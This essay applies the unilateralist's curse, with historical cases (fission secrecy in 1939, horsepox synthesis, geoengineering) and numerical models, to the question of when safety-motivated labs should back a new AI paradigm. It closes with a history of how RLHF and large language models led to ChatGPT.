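In January 1939 physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron strikes it. If each split released more neutrons, they could split other nuclei in a chain reaction, which might drive a reactor or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, had worried about such reactions for years and wanted his colleagues to keep their results from Nazi Germany. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought a chain reaction was unlikely and secrecy was wrong in principle. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) recounts that both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took this to mean playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard took it to mean preparing for the worst.

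On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was working on the same problem. Szilard's recollections in *The Intellectual Migration* describe a clear request not to publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. In Weart's summary, the letter was more tentative. It said that perhaps physicists should take steps to prevent publication, that nobody had agreed on anything yet, and that Szilard would send a cable if they did. After weeks without a cable, the French assumed that he had dropped the idea. In mid-March they published their finding that fission does release neutrons.

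Only the Columbia physicists had done a similar experiment. They had found the neutrons too and had sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, but Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi to hold the work back. Fermi still disagreed, but he said he would go along with the majority, and he asked the journal to delay printing.

At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a fuller proposal. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed to cooperate, and Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts. Joliot-Curie replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, and that he would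 publish. Columbia then released its papers as well.

In April *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). According to Weart, the publication convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. It led scientists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps the Soviet Union, to alert their governments, which then began to support research.

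The curse explains part of this. Both sides feared Hitler, but they disagreed about the danger of publishing, and one publication was enough to make the results public. The French thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. Weart considers this correct for the bombs physicists then had in mind, since nobody had seriously considered separating the rare form of uranium a bomb needs, and nobody knew of plutonium. The group that saw the least danger in publishing therefore decided for everyone.

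But the French could also lose the credit, and perhaps the money to develop nuclear power, if others published first. They doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees supported. A press release had also wrongly credited the Washington group with the French discovery, so the secret seemed to be out already. The French were making a replacement argument, that a step does little harm because someone else would soon take it anyway. A credible promise from the other laboratories might have answered this argument, but better estimates of the danger would not have.

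Joliot-Curie was also a spoiler, since the pact needed every capable laboratory and his refusal ended it.

### Secrecy in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American journals kept publishing on it. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors and persuaded a Columbia graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back his thesis. The government committee responsible for fission research left decisions about secrecy to the physicists.

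In June 1940 the *Physical Review* published a paper by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson on the production of neptunium, the first step towards plutonium. Weart says they had missed the connection with fission. They overlooked the danger more than they underestimated it, and reasoning about what it means to be decisive cannot help someone who does not realize there is a decision to make.

The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, to organise the withholding of fission papers, which Szilard had been unable to do. Breit, who sat on a committee of the National Research Council, wrote to journal editors on his own initiative and asked them to send him any paper related to fission before printing it. His committee would release harmless papers and circulate sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. He expected to publish the withheld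 work eventually, with its original dates, so its authors would not lose credit. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without any government involvement.

Breit needed the consent of only the editors, while Szilard had needed every laboratory to agree. Breit's committee also replaced many separate judgements with one, and his plan protected researchers' claims to their discoveries, which had been a concern of the French. Still, the plan might have failed a year earlier. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit he would have opposed such a procedure six months before, but now felt the country was practically at war.

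### Did the withheld graphite result matter?

The result historians discuss most is Fermi and Anderson's measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The measurement suggested that graphite, a form of carbon, would work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish it, but kept it secret after George Pegram, a senior colleague, made the same request.

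German physicists later measured a much higher absorption, gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart therefore thought publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) gives reasons to doubt this, based on a reanalysis of the experiments and translations of the German reports. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen put carbon's absorption at about 7.5 millibarns (a unit for how readily a nucleus captures neutrons). The modern value is 3.2, and Fermi and Anderson's unpublished figure was 3.0, so publishing it would have contradicted the German result. But another German physicist soon found that boron impurities explained part of the absorption. The army knew this when it rejected graphite in February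 1942, but thought German industry could not make anything purer.

The army was probably right. According to Park and colleagues, the best German graphite absorbed neutrons as if it contained 6.6 parts per million of boron, compared with 1.4 for the graphite that completed the first American reactor. The Americans had an exceptionally pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. Germany had nothing similar, and it needed its scarce coke for steel. Publishing the American figure would have shown German physicists that pure carbon worked, but they would still have had no source of it. The secrecy therefore probably made less difference to the German programme than Weart supposed, although he says Soviet and British scientists also neglected carbon.

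### Horsepox

In 2016 David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta made infectious horsepox virus from pieces of DNA they had ordered from a company. The work took about six months and $100,000, according to Defense One's *It's Getting Too Easy to Create Dangerous Viruses* (2017). Horsepox does not infect people, but it is closely related to the virus that causes smallpox, which killed perhaps 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. Someone could use the same methods to recreate smallpox.

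Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a New York company, paid for the work because it hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Evans also wanted to advance research on pox viruses and to show that scientists could now recreate one in practice. He sat on the World Health Organization committee that oversees smallpox research. In 2015 he had disclosed that he was discussing a contract with a company interested in synthesising a pox virus, but he announced the result only in November 2016, when the virus already existed. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist who was at the meeting, called it "a unilateral act" in an interview for NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018).

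A journal also had to agree to publish the work. NPR reported that a couple of journals did not want the manuscript and that at least one of them mentioned biosecurity. The Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) attributes the rejections at least partly to biosecurity concerns. Neither account names the journals. *PLOS ONE* then accepted the paper and published it in January 2018.

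Journals are thus a second group of actors, any one of which can publish the paper. If each journal independently has a one in five chance of wrongly accepting a harmful paper, authors who try up to three journals have a 49% chance of publishing it, and authors who try up to ten have an 89% chance. A careful editor would therefore ask whether other journals had already refused the paper, and why, since a few independent refusals can outweigh even a more reliable reviewer's approval.

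At *PLOS ONE*, a committee of about seven people discussed the paper and agreed unanimously that the benefits outweighed the risks. But they consulted no outside security experts, and their chair was a pox virologist who knew Evans well. If the members shared the same blind spots, their unanimity was weaker evidence than it seems. One member saw letters of protest only a few days before publication, though he doubted they would have changed his mind.

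### The dispute over horsepox

Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, argues that the case for a new vaccine requires four assumptions to be true: existing smallpox vaccines descend from horsepox, horsepox is safer than they are, current vaccines are not safe enough, and someone wants to buy a new one. Koblentz doubts all four. The strain the team copied, which came from a Mongolian horse in 1976, has some broken genes that are intact in nearly all vaccine strains, so it is probably not their ancestor. Newer vaccines already avoid the heart problems that Tonix cited, and the US government had said it would rather improve them than pay for a new kind.

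Other critics focused on the risk. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argued that publication made it technically easier to create smallpox and that the benefits did not justify this. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, thought it reasonable to ask the journal to hold back some details until after a wider discussion.

The two scientists, Noyce and Evans, replied in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018). They accepted that the method could be used to make smallpox, but said skilled scientists could already find the necessary knowledge in published papers and the work still took rare expertise. They hoped the same tools would help create vaccines and cancer treatments. They had obtained their institution's approvals and a legal review, and four Canadian federal agencies had evaluated the paper. They thought attempts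 to oppose new technologies always fail, so governments should control dangerous viruses rather than the methods for making them.

Some independent experts partly agreed. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall wrote in *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus* (2017) that the experiment demonstrated abilities scientists already assumed existed. Endy, however, said the paper reporting the experiment contained techniques he would not have known how to perform.

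Gregory Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether the horsepox work was a case of the unilateralist's curse. The curse describes the publication better than the synthesis. At least one journal had considered the biosecurity risk and declined to publish the paper, and another then judged it worth publishing. There is little evidence that other laboratories had thought of making horsepox and refrained because of the danger, so we can infer little from their inaction about whether the synthesis was wise.

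Commercial interest also influenced the decision to synthesise the virus. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention held a natural sample, which Evans located in 2014. He did not pursue it because he feared that old restrictions on its use might prevent Tonix from selling a vaccine. Seth Lederman, the head of Tonix, told NPR that he would not have wanted to synthesise the virus if he had known a natural sample was available. Evans thought they had discussed it. Even partners in the same project had therefore failed to share a fact that might have stopped it. Lederman also said they may not have spent much time on the project's implications because it had seemed so unlikely to work.

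It is still uncertain whether publication was a mistake, because a small risk of catastrophe may exist for decades without anything happening. The objections did not stop similar work. In January 2020 Tonix announced that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. Hardly anyone reacted, as Koblentz (2020) noted in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*.

### Experiments with a shared climate

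A country that cools the planet cools it for everyone, including countries that would prefer it warmer. Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, tested what happens when anyone can do this. In their experiment, 144 students in Bologna played for money in teams of two, without any mention of climate. In the main part, six teams shared one outcome, the total number of units they bought. Two teams wanted a total of 2, two wanted 6 and two wanted 10. Each unit cost 4 points, and each team lost 10 points for every unit the total was above or below its ideal.

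The teams that wanted 10 therefore had a reason to keep buying until the total reached 10, even though the group as a whole would have earned the most at 6. In half the sessions, teams could also buy negative units to cancel other teams' purchases, as a country might deliberately warm the planet again.

| | Average total | Group earnings, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | 6 | 100% |
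| Cooling only, predicted | 10 | 87% |
| Cooling only, observed | 9.8 | 82% |
| Cooling and warming, predicted | 6 | 67% |
| Cooling and warming, observed | 6.0 | 34% |

When teams could only cool, the two that wanted the most cooling did 86% of it, and the total was close to their ideal. Allowing teams to reverse one another's choices made the average total almost perfect but cut earnings to a third of the maximum, because teams spent money cancelling each other out. The total also swung widely from round to round and was exactly 6 in only 4.4% of cases. Bostrom and colleagues warned about this kind of wasteful conflict, and the result suggests that being able to undo a unilateral step may be a poor safeguard when several actors can do the undoing.

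The teams knew exactly what each total would do and differed only in what they wanted, so these results are not evidence for the curse in its strict sense. They show what economists call free-driving, which better information would not reduce. Real countries would probably differ both in the temperature they want and in their predictions, since they would be unsure what an intervention would do to rainfall or harvests.

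### Geoengineering start-ups

Stardust Solutions, a US-Israeli company, is developing engineered particles to reflect sunlight and promotes them as a safer option. *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026) reported in September that the company wants governments as its customers. The Daily Tribune's *Chilling effect* (2026) called the technology untested and described scientists' concerns that it could disrupt the weather and that the motive is profit.

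Critics and supporters disagree about whether research can establish the technology's effects before anyone uses it at scale. Scientists quoted by CleanTechnica (2026) about solar geoengineering in general called it naive to expect small "safe" experiments to reveal the effects of full deployment, because natural changes in clouds and ocean currents would hide the signal. Doron Kushnir (2026) argues in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* that engineered particles can help build the measuring tools that any decision would require. If the critics are right, estimates of the effects will remain unreliable until deployment. The unilateralist's curse is strongest when the errors in such estimates are large.

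Stardust will not cool the planet on its own as long as it waits for a government to hire it. But it can develop the particle alone, and a finished product might let more governments act alone. Sources disagree about how many could do so. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports research finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the climate. In *Planetary Power*, Lazard (2026) is more worried, because states and companies increasingly seem to be seeking a strategic advantage while regulation lags behind.

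A safer particle could increase the expected damage. Suppose four governments could each deploy a particle, and their errors in judging the harm have a standard deviation of 1. If deployment would do a harm of 2, at least one government wrongly goes ahead 8.8% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.18. If a safer particle halves the harm to 1, each government is more likely to mistake deployment for a good idea, so the chance rises to 49.9% and the expected loss to 0.50. The safer particle clearly helps only if it makes deployment beneficial or nearly harmless, or if governments also get better at judging deployment.

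Money may limit what small companies can do. Make Sunsets, another start-up, sells "cooling credits" to pay for releasing reflective particles. Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*, reported in December that the company had 13 months of cash left. A paper only has to be published once, but lasting cooling needs repeated releases, so a company that can start releasing particles on its own may be unable to keep doing so.

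### What these cases can establish

The fission, horsepox and geoengineering cases are well known because somebody acted, or seemed likely to, and others objected. Cases chosen this way cannot show how often well-meaning groups take harmful steps alone. Steps that everyone considered and rejected usually leave no record, because a laboratory that drops a dangerous idea has little reason to write about it. Historians know about Szilard's withheld paper because his correspondence survived.

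The missing cases can make the record misleading. Suppose five actors each follow their own estimates, with the same errors as before, and half of all initiatives are worth +1 and half −1. Nearly every good initiative goes ahead, as do 58% of the harmful ones. A historian who could observe only the initiatives that went ahead would find that about 63% were good. Acting alone can therefore turn out well most of the time even when the group has a strong bias toward acting.

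The cases are better evidence about whether the conditions for the curse occur together in practice. In both 1939 and 2018, one decision to publish was enough to make the work public, informed people disagreed about the danger, and some of them had held back. But those who went ahead also stood to gain credit or money each time, so neither case can show how much honest error alone contributed. Committees such as Breit's could provide better evidence because they see both the papers they stop and those they release.

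## When does backing a supposedly safer kind of AI fall under the curse?

The French neutron measurement of 1939 had its effect as soon as it was published, but a lab that shows a safer AI design can work reduces risk only if other developers build on that design. The lab's results may speed up the whole field whether or not others adopt the design. The lab therefore has to estimate several quantities at once, and a modest error in any of them can make a harmful project look worthwhile.

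### The value of backing a paradigm

A simple formula separates these estimates:

V = q × g − a

Here q is the chance that the support makes the paradigm prevail, meaning the paradigm becomes the basis for most of the field's most powerful systems. If it prevails, the risk of catastrophe falls by g. The added risk from bringing powerful AI closer is a. A safety-motivated actor should back the paradigm only if V is above zero.

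Suppose g is 5 percentage points and a is 1. An actor who puts q at 10% gets a value of −0.5, while one who puts it at 30% gets +0.5. They agree on how safe the paradigm is and how much the work would speed up AI, but reach opposite decisions because they disagree about how likely other developers are to adopt it. The work breaks even when q equals a divided by g, or 20%. Few paradigms have ever come to dominate AI, so actors have little experience for telling a 10% chance from a 30% one.

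Disagreement about the other two quantities has the same effect. If q is 10%, an actor who thinks that g is more than 10 points, or that a is less than half a point, will also want to go ahead.

Suppose q is really 10%, and five labs estimate it independently with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. By the formula, their estimates of V have a standard deviation of 0.5, which is as large as the harm itself. In the earlier model, the chance that at least one lab wrongly goes ahead is then 57.8%. If the standard deviation for q is 20 points, the chance is 84.2%.

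People can also overestimate g. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but not safe enough for society to benefit. If a new paradigm halves the risk from each system but leads developers to release three times as many, the total risk rises by half. The safer geoengineering particle raised the same problem.

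### Where the acceleration cost comes from

Guest and colleagues discuss alignment, by which they mean making AI systems act as their developers intend. They argue that safeguards should advance faster than dangerous capabilities, and that some safety work may advance those capabilities more than the safeguards. Their reasoning also applies to new AI paradigms.

Much of the acceleration comes from usefulness, because a system that does what people want is a better product. The same technique often improves both safety and usefulness. For example, RLHF, which trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs, can teach a model to refuse harmful requests and to write better summaries. A better product earns money that the developer can spend on training the next one, and it may draw other companies into the field. It can also help researchers build the next system, an effect that has presumably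 grown since 2023.

Safety research can also produce insights that make AI more capable. Guest and colleagues cite a team that credited interpretability research (the study of how a trained model works internally) with inspiring a way to let models handle longer texts. Some researchers may present capability work as safety work to get funding. This is hard to prevent because both kinds of work need similar skills and computing power. People who hear warnings that AI could be dangerous may also conclude that it could be powerful, which may encourage them to build it.

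Guest and colleagues think the insights and the extra interest may add little, since many developers already pursue more capable AI and the subject already gets plenty of attention. They also expect alignment work to be very beneficial overall if its supporters take precautions. Their analysis therefore gives reasons to estimate a separately for each project, but no general figure.

A further difficulty with a paradigm is that q and a tend to rise together. Developers won't abandon the leading approach for one that performs much worse, so a lab that wants its paradigm to prevail has to make it capable. In the example, spending enough to raise q from 10% to 30% is worthwhile only if a stays below 1.5 points.

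Secrecy involves a similar trade-off. Guest and colleagues suggest sharing some findings only with people who work on safeguards, but they warn that this makes the findings harder to check and build on. Restricted sharing would reduce a, but probably also q, because a paradigm cannot spread through the field if most developers don't know about it.

Some researchers argue that *a* can even be negative, because making easy improvements now leaves fewer for later, when progress might otherwise be more abrupt. In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, objects that people have used this argument to defend speeding up algorithms, investment and public understanding, which would leave almost nothing to slow progress later. It is simpler to assume that earlier work lets people do more afterwards, so an actor who relies on a negative *a* should be able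 to say what would slow progress later.

### Do the conditions for the curse hold?

*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* points out that the conditions for the curse need to hold only approximately. For AI paradigms, some hold well and others only in part.

Labs share some goals, since none of them wants a catastrophe. But Guest and colleagues note that developers may keep much of the profit from their systems while society bears most of the risk. Suppose five labs estimate the value of a paradigm whose true value is −1, and their errors have a standard deviation of 1. If each lab would also gain something it values as much as a 0.5-point fall in risk, the chance that at least one goes ahead rises from 57.8% to 84.2%. A charitable foundation has less to gain from sales, so the model probably describes it better than it describes a company.

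The number of actors is harder to determine. Counting only the labs able to develop the paradigm can give too low a number. Bostrom and colleagues observe that some people cannot take a step because they once judged it a bad idea and stopped preparing for it, and people who think advanced AI is too dangerous to build seldom start AI labs. Suppose ten groups could have become labs, but only the five most optimistic did. The chance that at least one of the five backs a paradigm worth −1 is then 82.2%, the same as for ten actors, because the five include the most optimistic of the ten. Averaging the five labs' estimates would help less than it seems to, since the average would be about 0.74 too high.

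### Starting a paradigm and making it prevail

One lab can unilaterally start a paradigm by publishing a method or building a system that proves it works, but making the paradigm prevail usually requires several other developers to agree to switch.

Suppose a paradigm prevails only if at least three of the five leading labs build on it, and one has already decided to. If each of the other four has an independent 10% chance of following, the chance q that at least two do so is about 5%. With g at 5 and a at 1, the value of starting is −0.74. If each has a 30% chance, q is about 35% and the value is +0.74. Tripling each lab's chance of following raises q nearly sevenfold, so labs whose estimates of their rivals' willingness differ moderately can reach opposite conclusions about whether to start.

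This also makes being decisive a worse sign than it was for the scientists with the dangerous paper. If no other lab would have started the paradigm, the others may have found it unsafe, which is evidence that g is small. They may also be reluctant to adopt it, which makes q small even if they are wrong about its safety. So a lab that is right about a paradigm but can't persuade anyone else can still do harm by backing it.

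The effect of backing a paradigm depends largely on whether developers can adopt the parts that make systems more capable without the parts that make them safer. If rivals copy a training method that improves capabilities but drop a burdensome feature that lets people inspect the systems, the lab speeds up AI development without reducing risk. If nobody adopts any of the work, it will also cause little acceleration. Partial adoption is probably the worst result, and a lab that publishes its work has little control over which parts others use.

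Labs don't all decide at once, which could help. Suppose five labs consider a paradigm in turn, each judges correctly 75% of the time, and good and bad paradigms are equally common. If the paradigm is harmful and each lab follows its own judgement, there is a 76% chance that at least one will back it. Now suppose that if the first lab decides against the paradigm, it announces this. If the second lab then judges the paradigm good, it has one judgement on each side and the odds are even, so a cautious lab would hold back. Its restraint gives the later labs no new information, and they hold back for the same reason. A harmful paradigm is then backed only if the first lab misjudges it, so the risk falls to 25%.

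That is a large improvement, but the group is only as reliable as its first member, and it loses 25% of the good paradigms. A vote using all five judgements would be wrong only about 10% of the time. The improvement also depends on the first lab announcing its decision, which it has little reason to do.

Reconsidering a decision over time also gives each lab more chances to make a mistake. If five labs each assess a paradigm worth −1 once a year for three years, with independent errors each time, the chance that at least one goes ahead rises from 57.8% in the first year to 92.5% over all three. The real increase would be smaller, because a lab's judgement this year will resemble its judgement last year. Still, a lab that decides against publishing can change its mind later, and publication can't be undone.

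Bostrom and colleagues assume in their model that an initiative has the same value whoever undertakes it, an assumption that fits this case poorly. Suppose publication would add 1 point of risk whoever publishes, and the paradigm's success would be worth 5 points. A leading lab that can build the paradigm into its own products might have a 30% chance of making it prevail, so publishing would have a value of +0.5. For a small lab with a 5% chance, the value would be −0.75. The small lab might do better to offer its result to the leading lab. The leading lab should not treat a small lab's restraint as strong evidence against publishing, since restraint may have been right only for the small lab.

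An internal project is a less final way of backing a paradigm than publication, since a lab can stop it. Suppose a lab thinks q is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, and publishing now has an expected value of zero. If a private trial would reveal the right figure but add 0.1 points of risk, and the lab published only if the figure was 30%, the expected value would be +0.15. But the lab has to be willing to stop, and a team that has worked on a design for two years may find reasons to continue. Departing staff may also take the idea elsewhere.

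### Choosing the most promising of several paradigms

Actors usually compare several paradigms and back the one that looks best, which introduces another bias. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if their estimates are unbiased, because the option that looks best is often one they have overestimated.

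This happens to a single decision-maker with no rivals. If three options are equally good and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is on average 0.85 too high. The bias shrinks when one option is clearly better, because the decision-maker is then more likely to choose it for its real merits. In their correction to the article, Smith and Winkler (2007) give the average overestimate as 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.21 when they are two apart. The original article gave 0.22 and 0.05, so the bias shrinks more slowly than first reported.

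Suppose a lab assesses four paradigms that are all worth −1. The highest of its four estimates is on average 1.03 above the truth, so the best-looking paradigm will typically seem to roughly break even, at about +0.03. About half the time, at least one estimate will be above zero and the lab will go ahead.

With several labs, this effect combines with the unilateralist's curse. Five labs that each assess four paradigms make 20 estimates, and one estimate above zero is enough to lead a lab to back a harmful paradigm. If all the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such estimate is about 97%. Shared errors lower that chance by an amount that depends on which labs or paradigms share them.

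| How errors are related | Chance that some lab backs a harmful paradigm |
|---|---|
| All 20 errors are independent | 96.8% |
| Each lab makes the same error about all four paradigms, but labs err independently | 57.8% |
| All five labs have the same four estimates, with independent errors about each paradigm | 49.9% |
| All labs make one error about every paradigm | 15.9% |

Real cases probably lie between these extremes. For example, a lab that underestimates how fast AI is advancing may misjudge the harm that every paradigm it considers would do by speeding up AI. But even if all five labs have identical estimates, the risk is about three times what it would be for one actor assessing one paradigm.

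If the labs' errors are independent, they may also back different paradigms. With 20 independent estimates, the five labs start about two of the four harmful paradigms on average. Each adds its own harm from acceleration, and the paradigms then compete for support.

This competition limits how many of the labs can be right. Suppose each of five labs backs a different paradigm and believes it has a 30% chance of making that paradigm prevail. If only one paradigm can prevail, the true chances add up to at most 100%, an average of 20% each. With g at 5 and a at 1 for every project, 20% is the break-even point. Each lab therefore expects to reduce risk by half a point, but together they cannot reduce it. The result would be better if developers could combine the paradigms or if the risks added by acceleration overlapped.

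Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayesian methods to combine each estimate with prior expectations. Suppose earlier experience suggests that the values of new paradigms average −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and that the errors in the estimates also have a standard deviation of 1. The adjusted value is then halfway between the estimate and −1. A paradigm estimated at +0.5 has an adjusted value of −0.25, and only an estimate above +1 justifies going ahead. If all five labs used this rule, the chance that one of them backs one of the four harmful paradigms would fall from 97% to 37%.

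That is still a high risk, because the adjustment corrects for how many paradigms each lab considered but not for how many labs could act. A lab that might be decisive needs an even higher threshold. The adjustment also depends on the starting expectation, and labs will disagree about whether a typical new paradigm does harm.

The best of four paradigms may still be harmful. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper about randomised experiments, distinguishes choosing the best option from estimating how good the chosen option is, and finds that the right correction depends on which task matters. A lab that has already decided to build powerful AI mainly needs to choose the best paradigm, while a foundation that could fund any paradigm or none also needs to know whether funding its favourite would be better than funding none.

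### Would someone else do it anyway?

The replacement argument, which the French physicists used in 1939, can be correct. Up to now, the formula has compared acting with a world in which nobody takes the step. If there is a probability r that someone else would take the same step at about the same time and in the same way, the lab makes a difference only when nobody else would have acted:

V = (1 − r) × (q × g − a)

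If r is 80%, the effect of a step worth −0.5 shrinks to −0.1, and that of a step worth +0.5 shrinks to +0.1. Replacement reduces harm and benefit by the same proportion, so it never turns a harmful step into a good one. At most, it makes the harm small enough that people decide based on something else, such as revenue or scientific credit.

Researchers had this dispute in the comments on Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), which defends his early work on the technique. One commenter objected that the work had no net effect if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by making AI more capable if they would not have. The reply was that doing things sooner and in a different way matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits.

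That answer is correct but incomplete. If a rival would have published two years later, the lab brings both the safety benefit and the acceleration forward by two years. To justify publishing now, the lab has to show that gaining two years on the safety work outweighs losing two years to prepare for more capable AI.

The argument can also succeed if others would supply one part of the work but not the rest. In the earlier step, with q at 10%, g at 5 and a at 1, the value was −0.5. It rises to +0.2 if there is an 80% chance that others would provide the part that speeds up AI, but only a 20% chance that they would provide the safety part. With those two chances reversed, it falls to −0.7.

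Guest and colleagues give some reason to expect the favourable case. Companies already have strong incentives to make AI useful but may neglect work that mainly reduces large-scale risks. But a lab cannot easily rely on this argument if it also expects its paradigm to spread because safety makes the product better. Companies would then have their own reasons to develop the safety part, so the lab would add less by doing it first.

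The argument becomes circular when every actor uses it. Suppose five labs all know that a step will add one point of risk if anyone takes it, and each values taking part as much as a 0.1-point fall in risk. A lab that is 95% sure someone else will act expects to add only 0.05 points of risk by acting, so it goes ahead. If all five think this way, they all act. If each instead expects the others to hold back, acting would add a full point of risk for a benefit worth only 0.1, so nobody acts. Either way, the labs' expectations about each other prove correct. When all five act, each can truthfully say that its own choice made no difference, although together they caused the whole harm.

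Ngo believes something like this happened in AI. He expects that the team behind ChatGPT justified its release partly by arguing that someone else would otherwise do it. He thinks the most likely "someone else" was another group of safety-motivated researchers using the same argument, and he calls the result "a colossal coordination failure". However well the historical record supports him, the logic holds wherever the likely replacements have similar aims and can be persuaded, unless one of them would act whatever the others did.

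Ngo also warns that people can imagine many versions of what would have happened without them and tend to favour those that justify what they already want to do. An estimate of r is therefore uncertain and likely to be too high. He recommends choosing as if on behalf of a much wider group. For the five labs, this means considering the result if all of them accept the argument, which is a loss of 1 point rather than 0.05.

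### What makes a decision more or less exposed

A decision to back a paradigm is more exposed to the curse when:

- the estimated q is close to the break-even point, a divided by g
- many groups could take the step, or could have if they had not already judged it unwise
- the actor picked the paradigm from a long list of similar candidates
- other developers can use the parts that speed up AI without the parts that make it safer
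- the step is a publication or a public demonstration of a working system.

It is less exposed when:

- the paradigm can advance only if several independent developers commit to it first
- labs that considered the paradigm and declined have explained why
- the work can stay internal until a trial settles the main uncertainty, and someone outside the team can stop it
- the safety benefit is large enough to outweigh the acceleration cost even on a sceptic's estimate of q.

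## Did safety-motivated researchers speed up language models in this way?

Between 2017 and 2022, researchers who worried about the dangers of AI helped to enlarge language models and turn them into chatbots. Some of them argued that language models were a safer route to powerful AI than the alternatives. The researchers' work almost certainly brought powerful AI closer, though estimates of how much differ. It is less clear that the unilateralist's curse explains why they did it. Three competing labs took much the same steps. Commercial pressure, self-serving arguments or mistakes the labs had in common would explain that better than one lab's unusual optimism would.

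### From simple tasks to ChatGPT

The most detailed account is Ngo's essay *What just happened?*. Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, so he saw some of these events himself. He reports others second-hand, or from books by the journalists Karen Hao and Sebastian Mallaby.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and a model learns to predict which they would prefer. The AI system then learns by trial and error to produce outputs that this model rates highly. The first paper on RLHF, in 2017, used it to teach agents simple behaviour in simulated environments. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei of OpenAI and Jan Leike and Shane Legg of DeepMind were among the researchers who wrote it, and all four were already concerned about the risks of advanced AI.

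Christiano and his colleagues saw RLHF as a first step. People cannot reliably rate work they do not understand, so the researchers planned to have AI systems help them, for instance by debating each other or by splitting a hard question into easier ones. Experiments on these ideas needed fairly capable language models, which gave safety researchers a reason to build larger ones. In 2019 Amodei told Hao that he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Geoffrey Irving, another OpenAI researcher, told Mallaby that the team had struggled to make models obey instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger".

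The researchers did not all agree about scaling. Mallaby's book describes Christiano, Amodei and Irving as supporters of aggressive scaling, but Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. As Ngo understands it, Christiano opposed the strategy inside the company. Amodei later led the training of the much larger GPT-3 on 10,000 graphics processors. Ngo believes Amodei also wanted to extend OpenAI's lead over China, a separate aim from making safety research possible.

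OpenAI also published a paper on scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power. The paper did a lot to persuade academic researchers that human-level AI was plausible. Ngo at first criticised Amodei for being unwilling to hold the paper back. He withdrew the criticism after one commenter said that OpenAI had kept the results private for about six months and another said they had heard that Amodei opposed publication. Ngo still finds it hard to see how the paper could have been published against Amodei's wishes, since Amodei led the work.

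DeepMind had concentrated on agents that learned by reinforcement in games and virtual worlds. Such an agent looks for whatever behaviour earns the most reward, which may not be what its designers wanted. A language model begins by imitating human writing, so its behaviour might be easier to predict. Ngo remembers people at DeepMind arguing that language models were safer, so speeding up their development would help, though he does not remember who argued it first.

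According to Mallaby, Irving's move from OpenAI to DeepMind "tipped the balance" there. Irving knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. He could not reveal this, but he urged his new colleagues to do more. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he later led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had expected RLHF to be too simple to work, but later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot".

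The last steps took place at OpenAI. In 2021 John Schulman, one of its founders, was working on WebGPT, a model that could browse the web. Ngo recalls him presenting this as alignment work, arguing that models able to look things up might be more honest, and several safety-motivated researchers joined him. A colleague commented on the essay that they had told everyone involved at the time that this was a poor argument. Meanwhile, OpenAI used RLHF to make GPT-3 follow instructions, producing InstructGPT. ChatGPT, which one researcher described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", drew on both projects. OpenAI released it in November 2022.

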